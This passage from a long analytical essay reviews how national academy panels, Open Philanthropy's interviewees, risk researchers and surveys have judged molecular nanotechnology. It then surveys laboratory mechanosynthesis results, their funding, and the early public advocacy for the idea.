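Smalley, Jones and Moriarty each chose to criticize molecular nanotechnology, and their colleagues may not share their views. A panel appointed by a national academy is more likely to represent the profession. Two such panels, one British and one American, considered the idea soon after Drexler and Smalley exchanged letters. Both were covering much larger subjects, and each gave it only a few pages.

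### The British working group of 2004

In 2003 Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, commissioned a study of nanotechnology from the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, and the Royal Academy of Engineering. John Ryan (2004), a member of the working group, wrote in *Nanotechnology: separating fact, fiction, hype and hope* that the group was to assess the possible effects on health, safety and the environment, along with the social and ethical issues.

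The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, published on 29 July 2004, was mostly about materials already in production or close to it. The working group worried that people might inhale manufactured nanoparticles, and that carbon nanotubes might harm the lungs as asbestos does. It wanted regulators to treat such particles as new chemicals, but saw no reason for a moratorium on research. Ryan's article mentions grey goo only as the subject of newspaper headlines that followed remarks by the Prince of Wales.

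The working group's report discusses molecular manufacturing on parts of two pages, 28 and 109, both of which Open Philanthropy examined in 2015. On page 28, the group said that researchers could already build very rudimentary structures atom by atom, but it treated as speculation the idea that tiny machines working in parallel could manufacture materials this way. It wrote that it had found "no evidence of the possibility" of such machines in peer-reviewed journals and had seen no interest in developing them from industry or mainstream scientists.

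According to Open Philanthropy, the two pages cite only the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of Whitesides, the Harvard chemist who favoured biological designs. The working group therefore dismissed the machines without citing *Nanosystems*, the book that contains the calculations.

The working group's remark about mainstream interest is still good evidence. Its senior scientists and engineers had spent a year studying the field and were in a position to know whether their colleagues cared about molecular manufacturing, and Drexler himself has complained that little coordinated effort goes into it. The remark about the literature is harder to defend, because Drexler had argued for the possibility in a scientific journal in 1981 and the working group cited a later paper he co-wrote. The remark is true only if "evidence" means experiments and excludes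 theoretical argument.

Drexler objected the following April in a short letter to Howard Lovy's blog NanoBot, provoked by remarks from Lord Broers, then president of the Royal Academy of Engineering. In the letter, *Engines of Distortion*, Drexler (2005) complained that the Royal Society report had twice misstated his views, each time citing publications in which he said the opposite. He did not identify the passages. He may have meant its description of the assembler as a machine able to make any object by selecting atoms from its surroundings. If so, his complaint had some basis, since he had conceded in 1986 that there were limits to what assemblers could build.

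The case for distortion was weak, though. In the comments under the letter, Moriarty quoted *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler had written that assemblers would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern". He asked whether that was also a distortion or whether Drexler stood by it. A hurried reader could easily take "virtually any stable pattern" to mean "any object".

The more damaging complaint is that the working group judged the wrong machine. Open Philanthropy thought both pages were aimed at the small mobile assembler proposed in 1986, and that it was unclear whether the criticism applied to a fixed factory. Yet the group had a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, presumably the one in which they argued that a factory needs no free-roaming replicators.

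In the exchange on Lovy's blog, Moriarty thought that a laboratory could already have attempted the simplest step of mechanosynthesis, even at a rate of one reaction a day or a week, yet the literature contained no example. Damian Allis, a theoretician who works on such tools, replied that the lack of an experimental proposal has never been a convincing argument against a possibility in any active field. Moriarty said that this was not his argument, and that he had never ruled out the technology for a small set of materials. Both men could have accepted the working group's sentence about "no evidence of the possibility" as a description of the laboratory record without being able to conclude from it that the machines are impossible.

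### The American committee of 2006

The American panel examined the question more carefully. A 2003 law required the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US national academies, to review the federal nanotechnology programme and answer a separate question about feasibility. The council published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006).

James Williams, a materials scientist at Ohio State University, chaired the National Research Council's committee of 23, with the physicist Cherry Murray as his deputy. The council chose members who could judge a large research programme from many sides. They included university scientists, an IBM researcher, a former army chief scientist, the head of the X PRIZE Foundation and people from law, business and a community church. It was not a panel of specialists in mechanically guided chemistry. The committee held four public workshops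 as well as private meetings, and in February 2005 it heard from an advocate of molecular manufacturing, Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Whitesides was one of twelve outside reviewers of the draft. The council did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

Congress asked whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for making materials and devices. It did not ask about Drexler's machines. In self-assembly, unlike mechanosynthesis, heat knocks molecules about until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when they form ice. The National Research Council committee readily answered yes for both materials and devices, because manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors.

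The committee then chose to consider something harder, namely whether a manufacturing system could build complex products with molecular precision. Simple self-assembly would not be enough, it argued, because it has no way to correct errors. Suppose that each part joins wrongly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that an object with n parts contains no error at all is then:

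(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If one joint in a million goes wrong, an object with 1,000 parts comes out perfect 99.9 per cent of the time, but only about one in 22,000 objects with ten million parts does. Cells and factories avoid this problem by restricting how the parts can move, and by sorting and purifying components before the next stage. Any design for building large things from molecules needs machinery that does something similar.

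The discussion of Drexler's proposal is on pages 106 to 109, and much of that space consists of conclusions and notes. The committee wrote that the machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect thermodynamic efficiency to make large objects. It acknowledged that *Nanosystems* argues for all of these, but found the ideas difficult to evaluate because experiments had not demonstrated many of the key concepts. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems might eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

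The committee wrote much that an advocate could quote. It named no specific error in Drexler's calculations and said that his arguments use accepted scientific knowledge. It also wrote that many scientists foresee a distant future in which people can build nearly any stable chemical structure from the bottom up. Moriarty would not grant that much, and the committee gave no source for the claim. The committee compared Drexler's work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer who published an analysis of space travel by rocket in 1903, decades before anyone could attempt it.

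In the same pages, the committee also placed the work outside the mainstream of both conventional science and conventional engineering. It pointed out that calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it, and that the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. It saw a wide gap between what scientists foresee and the popular picture of cheap computers and buildings made molecule by molecule. The sentence comparing the work to Tsiolkovsky's also compares it to studies of the space elevator, which nobody has built.

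Both readings go too far if they treat the committee's uncertainty as a verdict. The committee named no error, but its chapter contains no attempt to rework the calculations, and calling a proposal difficult to evaluate does not certify it. The committee did not reject the proposal either. It declined to predict performance, including the speed and error rate that determine whether a factory could double its capacity in three hours or would fail because of its own errors. If nobody can predict them, nobody can cite the three-hour figure as an engineering forecast or rule it out.

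The committee's funding advice could equally be read in two ways. The committee thought it most appropriate to fund investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide a long-term vision. It wanted the relevant scientific communities to identify research that biochemists were not already pursuing, define the basic experimental steps and outline some proof-of-principle studies. This was partly a recommendation to fund molecular manufacturing, as an advocate could claim, but it favored researchers who could do experiments, which critics had been asking for and the advocates' work up to then mostly lacked.

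The National Research Council committee described the profession's opinion on one point, writing that most nanoscale scientists and engineers believe it is too early to try to predict what such systems could ultimately do. The committee was well connected, so its impression of its colleagues' views is some evidence, but it cited no survey. The opinion it reported is closer to a refusal to judge than to disbelief.

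The National Research Council committee said much less about danger. Under the same law, it was to consider whether the country needed standards or guidelines for responsible development, on topics that included self-replicating machines and their release into nature. In the preface, the committee set aside what it called the more futuristic aspects of nanotechnology, such as its use to develop artificial intelligence and "similar topics popularized in science fiction". It thought that assessing these would be premature and speculative, so it would address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks".

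This is a reasonable use of the committee's time, since it is hard to write safety standards for a machine whose performance nobody can predict. Calling the risk "perceived" rather than "real" is less reasonable, because it suggests that someone has investigated the risk and found nothing, when the committee had just said that it would not investigate. Two years after the British working group, a second national body had left the catastrophic argument unexamined without finding it wrong.

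### Five people and a grant-maker

Open Philanthropy's inquiry into atomically precise manufacturing (APM) began with concern about its risks. Its staff called the work a shallow investigation, and it consisted mainly of conversations with five people in 2014 and early 2015. Drexler and Phoenix were advocates, Jones and Moriarty were critics, and the fifth, Adam Marblestone, worked in a neurobiology group at MIT and was a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy.

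Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its staff had not evaluated the technical arguments themselves, which they thought would take substantial further work. They relied heavily on Drexler's view because he had done so much of the work in the field. Nick Beckstead, who prepared the write-up, disclosed that he had previously worked with Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. These limits don't make the findings wrong, and the choice of interviewees was fair to the critics. But the five interviewees were chosen because they already knew the subject, so their views can't be taken as those of scientists in general.

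The five interviewees generally found it plausible that some form of APM is feasible in principle. This is striking because two of them had spent a decade criticizing the idea, but the claim is broad. Moriarty had in mind a limited range of materials, and Jones still doubted the step from soft machines to hard ones, although he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not fully know which features the interviewees thought realistic, including production speed, product size and the capacity for self-replication. The danger depends on these features, since a slow device that makes small pieces of diamond would fit Moriarty's version of the claim without threatening anyone.

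The group disagreed about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought that a form of APM able to change society or pose substantial risks might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The other three expected it to take longer. The decade has now passed without a nanofactory, but this does not refute the forecast, which was only about what might be possible under two conditions, neither of which was met.

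GiveWell, the charity evaluator then running the Open Philanthropy project, published its notes of the Phoenix interview as *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). In them, he explained his fears by describing two ways the technology might develop. A government could pursue it in secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, and might need as little as ten years. Or hobbyists and academics could develop it gradually and in the open. He thought that, with a well-designed start, they had a reasonable chance of building objects about a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years, but not a factory that could copy itself. He had come to think the open route was safer, a reversal of his earlier position.

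He worried most about how fast a country could produce new weapons. A factory that copied itself once a day would become about a billion factories in 30 days (2³⁰). He imagined mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance, and objects that change a local climate by concentrating sunlight. He expected attack to be much easier than defence. If so, a country that saw a rival about to acquire the technology might think it too dangerous to wait, and strike first or impose very intrusive surveillance on the rival. The new weapons would also be so varied, and change so quickly, that it would be hard to keep the peace by threatening retaliation, as the nuclear powers have done.

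This is roughly Gubrud's argument about rivals who cannot risk starting second, and it has the same weakness, because it assumes the mature factory and then reasons about strategy. None of the other four interviewees was a specialist in war or deterrence, so their partial agreement about chemistry does not confirm the argument. Phoenix seems to have recognized this. He suggested that a private funder bring together experts to check his and others' analyses, including whether a secret government programme would probably lead to a devastating war. He also hoped that the threat might never materialize, just as people have left many dangerous uses of biotechnology untried.

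Experts disagreed less about grey goo than its fame would suggest. Phoenix said it would require a miniature, mobile factory and feedstock processor, a small, efficient computer in each machine, a system for harvesting materials, and machines too small to clean up easily. He still thought someone would likely try to make it eventually. Drexler repeated to Open Philanthropy that grey goo could not happen by accident, and Jones and Marblestone considered it a distant and perhaps unlikely possibility.

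The interviews also bear on the risk argument's claim that defence would come too late. The interviewees thought a sudden jump in dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless it came from a secret government programme. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was. Phoenix thought a government could hide one by recruiting competent physicists and chemists who were not famous enough to be missed. If he is wrong, the case for worrying now is much weaker, because governments would have years to respond.

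Open Philanthropy concluded that there was no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is feasible in principle, and it knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. It listed building a consensus, through meetings and commissioned research, among the things a philanthropist might pay for, but noted that similar efforts had run into difficulties. It makes sense to seek consensus first, because policy research on arms control for nanofactories will persuade few people while most doubt that nanofactories can exist.

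### Estimates from people who study catastrophe

Later assessments have come from people who already worry about global catastrophes. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, considers the subject as a possible career for people who want to improve the long-term future. The organization ranks the world's problems by how much good an extra worker could do, and it marks this one as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities.

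Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, which advises donors, put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle at between 20 and 70 per cent, and the chance that it will arrive by 2040 at about 4 or 5 per cent. He stressed that the 2040 guess was unstable. By advanced nanotechnology he meant any nanoscale machinery that could match or exceed the production power of atomically precise manufacturing (APM), by whatever route.

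Snodin's two guesses together imply a chance that the technology, if possible, arrives by 2040. This is the overall chance of arrival by 2040 divided by the chance that the technology is possible. If the chance that it is possible is 70 per cent, the implied figure is about 6 or 7 per cent. If that chance is only 20 per cent, the implied figure rises to between 20 and 25 per cent. Someone who doubts the chemistry but keeps Snodin's estimate for 2040 must therefore believe that the engineering would go quickly once the chemistry worked, which is an odd combination. The lower end of his range for feasibility probably belongs with a lower figure for 2040.

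These are one informed person's guesses. 80,000 Hours repeats them without making its own estimate, so the two sources count as one assessment. It is confident that simple forms of APM are possible, because molecular machines exist in nature and chemists have made simple artificial ones. It is unsure whether the advanced form would be good or bad overall. Its concerns include cheap destructive weapons, but better medicine and defences might reduce other dangers.

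People who study catastrophic risks for a living are more likely than most to take an unusual one seriously, so their interest is weak evidence of what chemists think. Their lack of enthusiasm is more informative. According to 80,000 Hours, Snodin estimated that the equivalent of about one person was working full time on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. 80,000 Hours thought there should be at least two or three, but it also expected clear warning signs, such as companies forming around the subject, and accepted that work begun now might come too early to matter. If even these people give the problem low priority, the argument has had little success with those most disposed to accept it.

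### Surveys, and what a consensus would require

The best-known numerical survey of the danger also comes from this community. In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute circulated an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimates usually quoted are a 5 per cent chance that weapons made with molecular nanotechnology will cause human extinction before 2100, and a 0.5 per cent chance that a nanotechnology accident will. The tenfold difference fits Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 revision, which made weapons the main concern.

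People who attend a conference about catastrophes are a poor guide to what scientists believe. The 5 per cent figure also combines the whole risk argument into one number. A respondent might reach it by giving the weapons a 50 per cent chance of existing before 2100 and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone if they do. Another might reverse the two figures and get the same answer. The first respondent thinks the weapons are much more likely to exist than the second does, and a chemist could correct only that part of either answer.

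In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and colleagues surveyed American nanotechnology researchers and compared their views with the general public's. The main result is in the paper's title, *Scientists worry about some health and environmental risks of nanotechnology more than the public*. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers deny every danger to protect their funding. But health and pollution are the worries that nanoparticles raise, and the British working group focused on the same ones. A chemist can worry about inhaled nanotubes and still think assemblers are absurd, or the reverse.

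The two national panels found MNT work outside the mainstream, and one of them called its claims too early to judge. Several scientists who knew the proposal well would not call every version of it impossible. None of the panels, interviews or surveys questioned a representative sample of chemists or physicists about each step of the MNT argument. The evidence therefore supports neither advocates who say that most experts privately accept the machines as possible nor critics who say that chemistry as a whole has examined the proposal and rejected it.

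A good survey would be hard to design. It would have to specify the machine, because respondents picturing the 1986 assembler would be answering a different question from those picturing a fixed factory. It would also have to ask separately about possibility, timing and danger. Many respondents might never have read the case for the machines. One of Open Philanthropy's interviewees said it is hard to find nanoscientists who know Drexler's work well. Answers from a random sample might therefore reflect the proposal's reputation more than its merits.

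Anonymity would also matter in a survey. Phoenix, an interested party, said that from the mid-1990s scientists who worked on APM began to face limits on their careers, partly because colleagues doubted it and partly because leaders in nanotechnology feared for their funding. If he is right, more scientists are sympathetic than have said so publicly, and a confidential survey would be one way to find out.

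## What laboratories have done and who has paid for it

Scientists' choice of experiments shows what they think is worth several years of work, whereas even a confidential survey would record only what they say about the machines. Grants show what funders think is worth paying for. Researchers also choose projects they can get money for, so their choices are a biased measure of their own views.

### Moving atoms one at a time

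A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and applies a small voltage. Electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, and the current I falls steeply as the gap d widens:

I ∝ exp(−2κd)

For a typical metal κ is about 10 per nanometre, so widening the gap by 0.1 nanometres divides the current by about seven. As the tip sweeps across the surface, ceramic actuators raise and lower it to keep the current steady, and the record of the tip's height is an image of the atoms. A related instrument, the atomic force microscope, measures the force on the tip and needs no current.

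To move an atom, the operator takes an image, stops the tip over the chosen atom and lowers it until the tip attracts the atom strongly enough to drag it sideways or lift it off. A second image shows whether the move worked. Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported in 1990 that they had dragged 35 xenon atoms across nickel at 4 K, just above absolute zero, to spell the company's name. Xenon barely bonds to anything, so this is weak evidence for mechanosynthesis, which has to break and make strong bonds.

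A group at Osaka University came much closer. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues gently pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope onto one atom of a silicon crystal at about 80 K and removed it without disturbing its neighbours. They also put a silicon atom into a vacancy. They applied no voltage, so mechanical force moved the atoms. Two years later Moriarty complained that nobody had mechanically removed a single hydrogen atom, but the Osaka group had already done so with silicon.

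In 2008 the Osaka group, now led by Yoshiaki Sugimoto, worked at room temperature on silicon covered with a layer of tin. When the group pressed the microscope's tip down, the atom at its end swapped places with the atom below. The group repeated the swap to write the letters "Si" with about a dozen silicon atoms in roughly an hour and a half.

### Ten months on diamond

Drexler's followers wanted to build with diamond. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network that grew out of work Freitas and Merkle began in 2000, finished a three-year computer study in 2007. It covered 65 reaction sequences and nine tools for making diamond, graphene and the tools themselves. According to the network, experiments to test some of the reactions received $3 million and began in October 2008. Moriarty carried out the experiments with support from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council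 (EPSRC).

A public funder was paying one of the proposal's best-informed critics to try it. Moriarty later told titotal, the computational physicist whose essay appeared in 2023, that ten months on diamond had produced only a few poorly resolved images. The main problem was the tip. On silicon, an operator can repair a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface, which leaves silicon on its end. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample for repair and then bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas a silicon crystal only needs to be heated to about 1,200°C and cooled.

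The group moved to silicon and had much more success there. For example, it made a switch out of surface atoms that the tip could flip mechanically. It never placed carbon on diamond. That failure shows how far the computer studies were from laboratory practice, but it did not refute the 65 reactions, because the experimenters could not see the surface well enough to test them.

### Carbon pairs on silicon

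The most advanced results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers list Freitas and Merkle among many co-authors. The company released the three papers described here as preprints that had not been peer-reviewed.

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, tackled the problem that an operator rarely knows which atoms are at the end of the tip. They turned the usual arrangement upside down. The workpiece is the flat end of a silicon probe, and the tools are tall, rigid molecules standing on the surface beneath it. Each tool is a carbon cage with one germanium atom built in, three legs, and a head made of two carbon atoms under an iodine cap. It acts as the microscope's tip and gives an image of the probe. To remove a hydrogen atom from the probe, the operator follows these steps:

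1. Scan the probe over a tool and choose a site from the image.
2. Raise the voltage to around 4 volts, which knocks off the iodine and leaves the carbon pair highly reactive.
3. Line the tool up with one hydrogen atom on the probe and set the voltage to zero.
4. Bring the two together by 0.2 nanometres, pull them apart and take another image.
5. If nothing has changed, repeat the approach 0.05 nanometres deeper each time.

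In the example they describe in detail, the hydrogen came off at a depth of 0.35 nanometres. The team calculated that an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer when the gap is wide. At 4 K, heat supplies only about 0.0003 electronvolts, so it would almost never carry the atom across. Pushing the two sides together removes the barrier. The procedure worked in 27 of 28 trials, so the step Moriarty had found missing in 2005 now seems fairly routine in one laboratory.

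Adding atoms is harder, because the tool has to release them. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used voltage pulses to strip two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, then pressed a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms against the exposed spot and withdrew it. The carbon pair stayed behind in 184 of 197 attempts. Nine transfers made an X of 18 carbon atoms. The team also placed a second pair on top of the first to form a four-carbon chain, a structure nobody had reported before.

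*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of Smalley's sticky-fingers objection. On bare silicon, a tool that held carbon on a germanium atom released the carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom off the surface instead. The outcome was so uncertain because the two competing bonds have almost equal calculated strengths, 5.21 electronvolts between the germanium and the carbon and 5.18 between the carbon and the surface. The team then replaced the germanium with carbon, which raised the first figure to 5.49. The new tool never released its carbon and instead removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K.

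Chemists can therefore sometimes control whether a manipulator's "finger" sticks to the atom it is moving. Smalley's "very short list" of reactions that work has grown by at least four: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding carbon to silicon and adding carbon to carbon. One company has carried out all four, on one kind of crystal.

| Work | What moved | Surface | Temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
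| IBM, 1990 | Xenon atoms, dragged | Nickel | 4 K | 35 atoms in a pattern |
| Osaka, 2003 | Single silicon atoms | Silicon | About 80 K | Removal and replacement |
| Osaka, 2008 | Silicon swapped for tin | Tin on silicon | Room temperature | About 12 atoms in 90 minutes |
| Barrera and colleagues | Hydrogen, removed | Hydrogen-covered silicon | Cryogenic | 27 of 28 trials |
| Cowie and colleagues | Carbon pairs, added | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 84 to 97 per cent success per step |
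| Blue and colleagues, second tool | Silicon, removed | Bare silicon | 4 K and 77 K | 163 of 163 attempts |

The company's claims need outside confirmation. Its researchers identified the products by matching microscope images to simulations and by observing how the tool's imaging changed after use. Blue and colleagues declare that every author works or has worked for the company, that it has filed patents, and that the underlying data are not public. Even 100 successes in a row are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent.

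### The distance to a factory

The Osaka pattern of 2008 was made at an average rate of about one atom every 450 seconds. *Nanosystems* proposed more than a million operations per second for each device, about 450 million times as fast. At the Osaka rate, the billion-atom replicator of *Engines of Creation* would take about 14,000 years to build, instead of 17 minutes. Cowie and colleagues give no rate for their transfers.

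Size explains part of this gap. For arms of the same shape and material, the frequency at which they can swing is inversely proportional to their length, so an arm 100 nanometres long should work about 100,000 times as fast as a one-centimetre scanner. To account for the rest, today's microscopes would have to complete each placement in about a tenth of a second. An operator who stops to take an image after every small movement, as the Ottawa procedure requires, cannot work that fast. A fast machine would have to work mostly without images, which makes its error rate crucial.

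Errors are still common. About one in 15 of the simplest carbon transfers failed, whereas Drexler thought an early assembler could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations, a rate nearly seven million times lower. The most complex sequence that Cowie and colleagues measured has four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, which gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing it. At 93 per cent per step, an unchecked run of 50 transfers, or 100 atoms, would have no errors about 3 per cent of the time. A 93 per cent success rate is still far better than the 20 per cent per step that had worried Moriarty. Blue and colleagues also removed a stray silicon atom as a first attempt at error correction, although they had to find it in an image first.

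The Ottawa method also avoids reloading tools, which a nanofactory would have to do millions of times a second. After each carbon transfer, the operator moves on to a fresh tool that chemists have made by ordinary synthesis. The transfers took place in an ultrahigh vacuum at 4 K, close to the conditions in which Jones could imagine Drexler's approach working.

### The route through water

Research on Drexler's preferred starting point, molecules that assemble themselves in water, is much larger and more respectable. In DNA origami, short strands of DNA fold a long one into a planned shape by pairing with chosen stretches of it. In their preprint survey *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) list boxes, gears and rotors among the results and note that one small batch can yield about 10¹² copies.

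DNA origami can make vast numbers of objects at once, which scanning probes can't, but it positions attached parts much less finely. A typical flat DNA origami structure has about 200 separate attachment points on 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, or one every six or seven nanometres, while neighbouring atoms in silicon are about a quarter of a nanometre apart. Shvydun and colleagues expect such techniques to make the larger vision possible. They also say that practical work has gone in a completely different direction from the speculative literature, and that scaling up remains a huge barrier.

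Chemists have built molecular machines too. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing and synthesizing them. Their machines include rings that slide along molecular axles and motors that turn in one direction. In 2017, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a programmable machine with an arm that swings a molecule between two reactive sites. The group could select which of four products the machine made by changing the chemicals in the flask. The products differ only in the three-dimensional arrangement of their atoms.

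Leigh's machine is the nearest thing in mainstream chemistry to a molecular assembly line, and he said at the time that he expected molecular robots to work in molecular factories within 10 to 20 years. That goal sounds like Drexler's, but Leigh's design principles are closer to those of Drexler's critics. In a 2007 review with Euan Kay and Francesco Zerbetto, he had argued, as Jones does, that designers must work with the random motion that dominates at this scale, so he doesn't think of molecular robots as shrunken industrial ones.

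Protein design has shown that the first stage of Drexler's 1981 plan was feasible. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and in 2022 his group reported designed proteins that fit together as axles and rotors. Baker's laboratory works mainly on medicines, vaccines and new enzymes. Nobody has used designed proteins to build the stiff, dry machines of Drexler's second stage, so the transition that Jones could not picture remains untested.

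The Foresight Institute gave its Feynman Prize to Baker in 2004 and to Stoddart in 2007, long before either won a Nobel. The advocates were good at spotting important work, though accepting the prize does not mean a scientist endorses the nanofactory.

### Who has paid

Some of the British public money for the idea went through its critics. In 2007 EPSRC held a week-long workshop on the "software control of matter", meaning the use of computers to direct how atoms or molecules are arranged. Jones directed the workshop, Moriarty took part, and it led to three research projects. The grants for those projects ended long ago, and the mechanosynthesis grant ended in 2013.

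In the United States, the National Nanotechnology Initiative left Drexler's machines out, but other agencies paid for related work. The Nanofactory Collaboration cites a 2007 call from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, for ways to make nanowires and similar structures with scanning tips. The Department of Energy held a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing (APM) in 2015 and later funded projects under that name. Its programme manager was David Forrest, who had defended the advocates' side at Nottingham. It is unclear whether the programme still exists as a separate effort.

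Zyvex, a Texas company founded in 1997 to build an assembler, was one of the earliest private ventures. Freitas and Merkle began collaborating while they worked there, and in 2005 the company filed a patent application on Freitas's method for making a mechanosynthetic tool. Its successor, Zyvex Labs, still works with atomic precision but has turned to a product that customers can use now. It sells equipment that uses a voltage to remove hydrogen from silicon, mainly for research on quantum devices.

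By far the largest known investment in mechanosynthesis came from Canadian Bank Note, a maker of banknotes and passports that wanted security features nobody could counterfeit. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) describes a C$220 million project by the company and its sister company, CBN Nano, with C$40 million from the government. BetaKit reported that Canadian Bank Note would contribute the other C$180 million. The government announcement presented the project as the first in the world to undertake atomically precise manufacturing (APM) on a commercial scale, but the Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* describes the company's spending as a way to find out whether such manufacturing is possible.

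The second description has proved more accurate. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, gave the project five years. Seven years later, the project's published results are patterns of a few atoms on the end of a probe. In *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, Wang, an early investor, calls them a breakthrough, but even he concedes that the company has not yet shown work on diamond surfaces or a workstation in which several tools operate together.

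Wang also traces the company to Nanofactory Inc., a secretive start-up that was already hiring in 2009. If Wang is right, Open Philanthropy overlooked this work in 2015, when it found no focused research effort on APM anywhere. The work was a long way from being dangerous, but Open Philanthropy's missing it should lower confidence that outsiders would notice a small private programme.

The advocates' own resources were far smaller. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' donated time and equipment at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007, rising to $800,000 a year with Moriarty's grant. It now says that building a nanofactory "was" its long-term goal, although Freitas and Merkle's circle published a development plan for one in 2025. In a 2025 newsletter, the Foresight Institute offered molecular nanotechnology grants of around $10,000 each, alongside $5 million a year for projects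 on advanced AI.

The funders did not treat the technology as a danger in any of this spending. The Canadian announcement mentions jobs, health care, pollution and solar energy, but not weapons or self-replication.

### Why so few have tried

Mechanosynthesis may have received little money because most funders thought it unlikely to work, or because its reputation put them off. Moriarty's experience supports the first explanation. He had funding and skill but gave up diamond within about a year for practical reasons. The Foresight Institute's small grants also support it, since an organization founded by Drexler has no reason to fear association with his ideas.

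Reputation could still explain part of the neglect, because closely related work gets funded under other names. Barrera and colleagues describe how physicists have made single-atom transistors by removing hydrogen from silicon and letting other molecules react at the exposed sites. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Such projects need many of the same instruments and skills as mechanosynthesis. But they promise useful devices much sooner than a nanofactory would, so even a funder who had never heard of grey goo might prefer them.

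The absence of a result is stronger evidence that it can't be achieved if someone has seriously tried. In 2005 no one had mechanically removed a hydrogen atom, which seemed to count against the advocates, but once a company had spent enough time and money on the problem, the reaction worked nearly every time. The absence of a successful placement of carbon on diamond is stronger evidence, because a capable group tried and had to stop. No one has published an attempt to build a working gear or bearing by mechanosynthesis, so their absence is hardly evidence that they can't be built.

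## Who made the case in public, 1986 to 2011

Most laboratories did not work on mechanosynthesis, and the public heard about it from a handful of people outside chemistry and physics departments, who wrote books, ran conferences and answered critics on the early web. This helps explain who believed the argument first, and why many chemists knew it as a popular enthusiasm before they saw any calculations. It has no bearing on whether the machines would work.

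### Drexler's first audiences

Drexler started out in space engineering. As an MIT student in the 1970s, he worked on the space settlements that the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill was promoting, and he was active in the L5 Society, a club that campaigned for them. After publishing *Engines of Creation* in 1986, he was a visiting scholar in Stanford's computer science department, where he taught a course on molecular nanotechnology. MIT awarded him a doctorate in the subject in 1991. His supervisor was Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research.

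The idea caught on first among programmers. Garfinkel, a student at MIT when a Nanotechnology Study Group formed there, recalled that its handouts showed gears and bearings made of atoms but its members were computer scientists. They assumed that some such design would work, and discussed how it would affect medicine, industry and war. Drexler's explanation was that computer scientists are really engineers, who value "tiny, fast, controllable things" and are used to technological revolutions, whereas chemists concentrate on what they can study today.

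When Garfinkel showed Drexler's papers to scientists, many laughed and others refused to comment. Rick Danheiser, an MIT chemist, thought some of the drawings showed molecules that could not exist. But he also said the enthusiasts were doing "a great service" by making chemistry glamorous, and he hesitated to discourage them. So at least one chemist had a professional reason to be kind to the idea in 1990, well before anyone accused chemists of attacking it for professional reasons.

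Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, who had studied chemistry at MIT, set up the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986 to prepare society for the technology. The institute held its first conference in October 1989. Merkle (1989) had announced it in *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* as an invitational meeting for about 150 people. Stanford's computer science department hosted the conference, and the chemical company DuPont helped fund it. An earthquake forced most of the sessions into a hotel.

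The programme in the Foresight Institute's *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* lists 17 talks. Eight were about fields that already had results, such as protein design, molecular modelling and the positioning of atoms, and the speakers included scientists from IBM, Bell Labs, DuPont and Japan's RIKEN institute. Most of the others dealt with computation, economics, risk or Drexler's own proposals. Bill Joy, then a vice-president of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked what people could do with a trillion processors.

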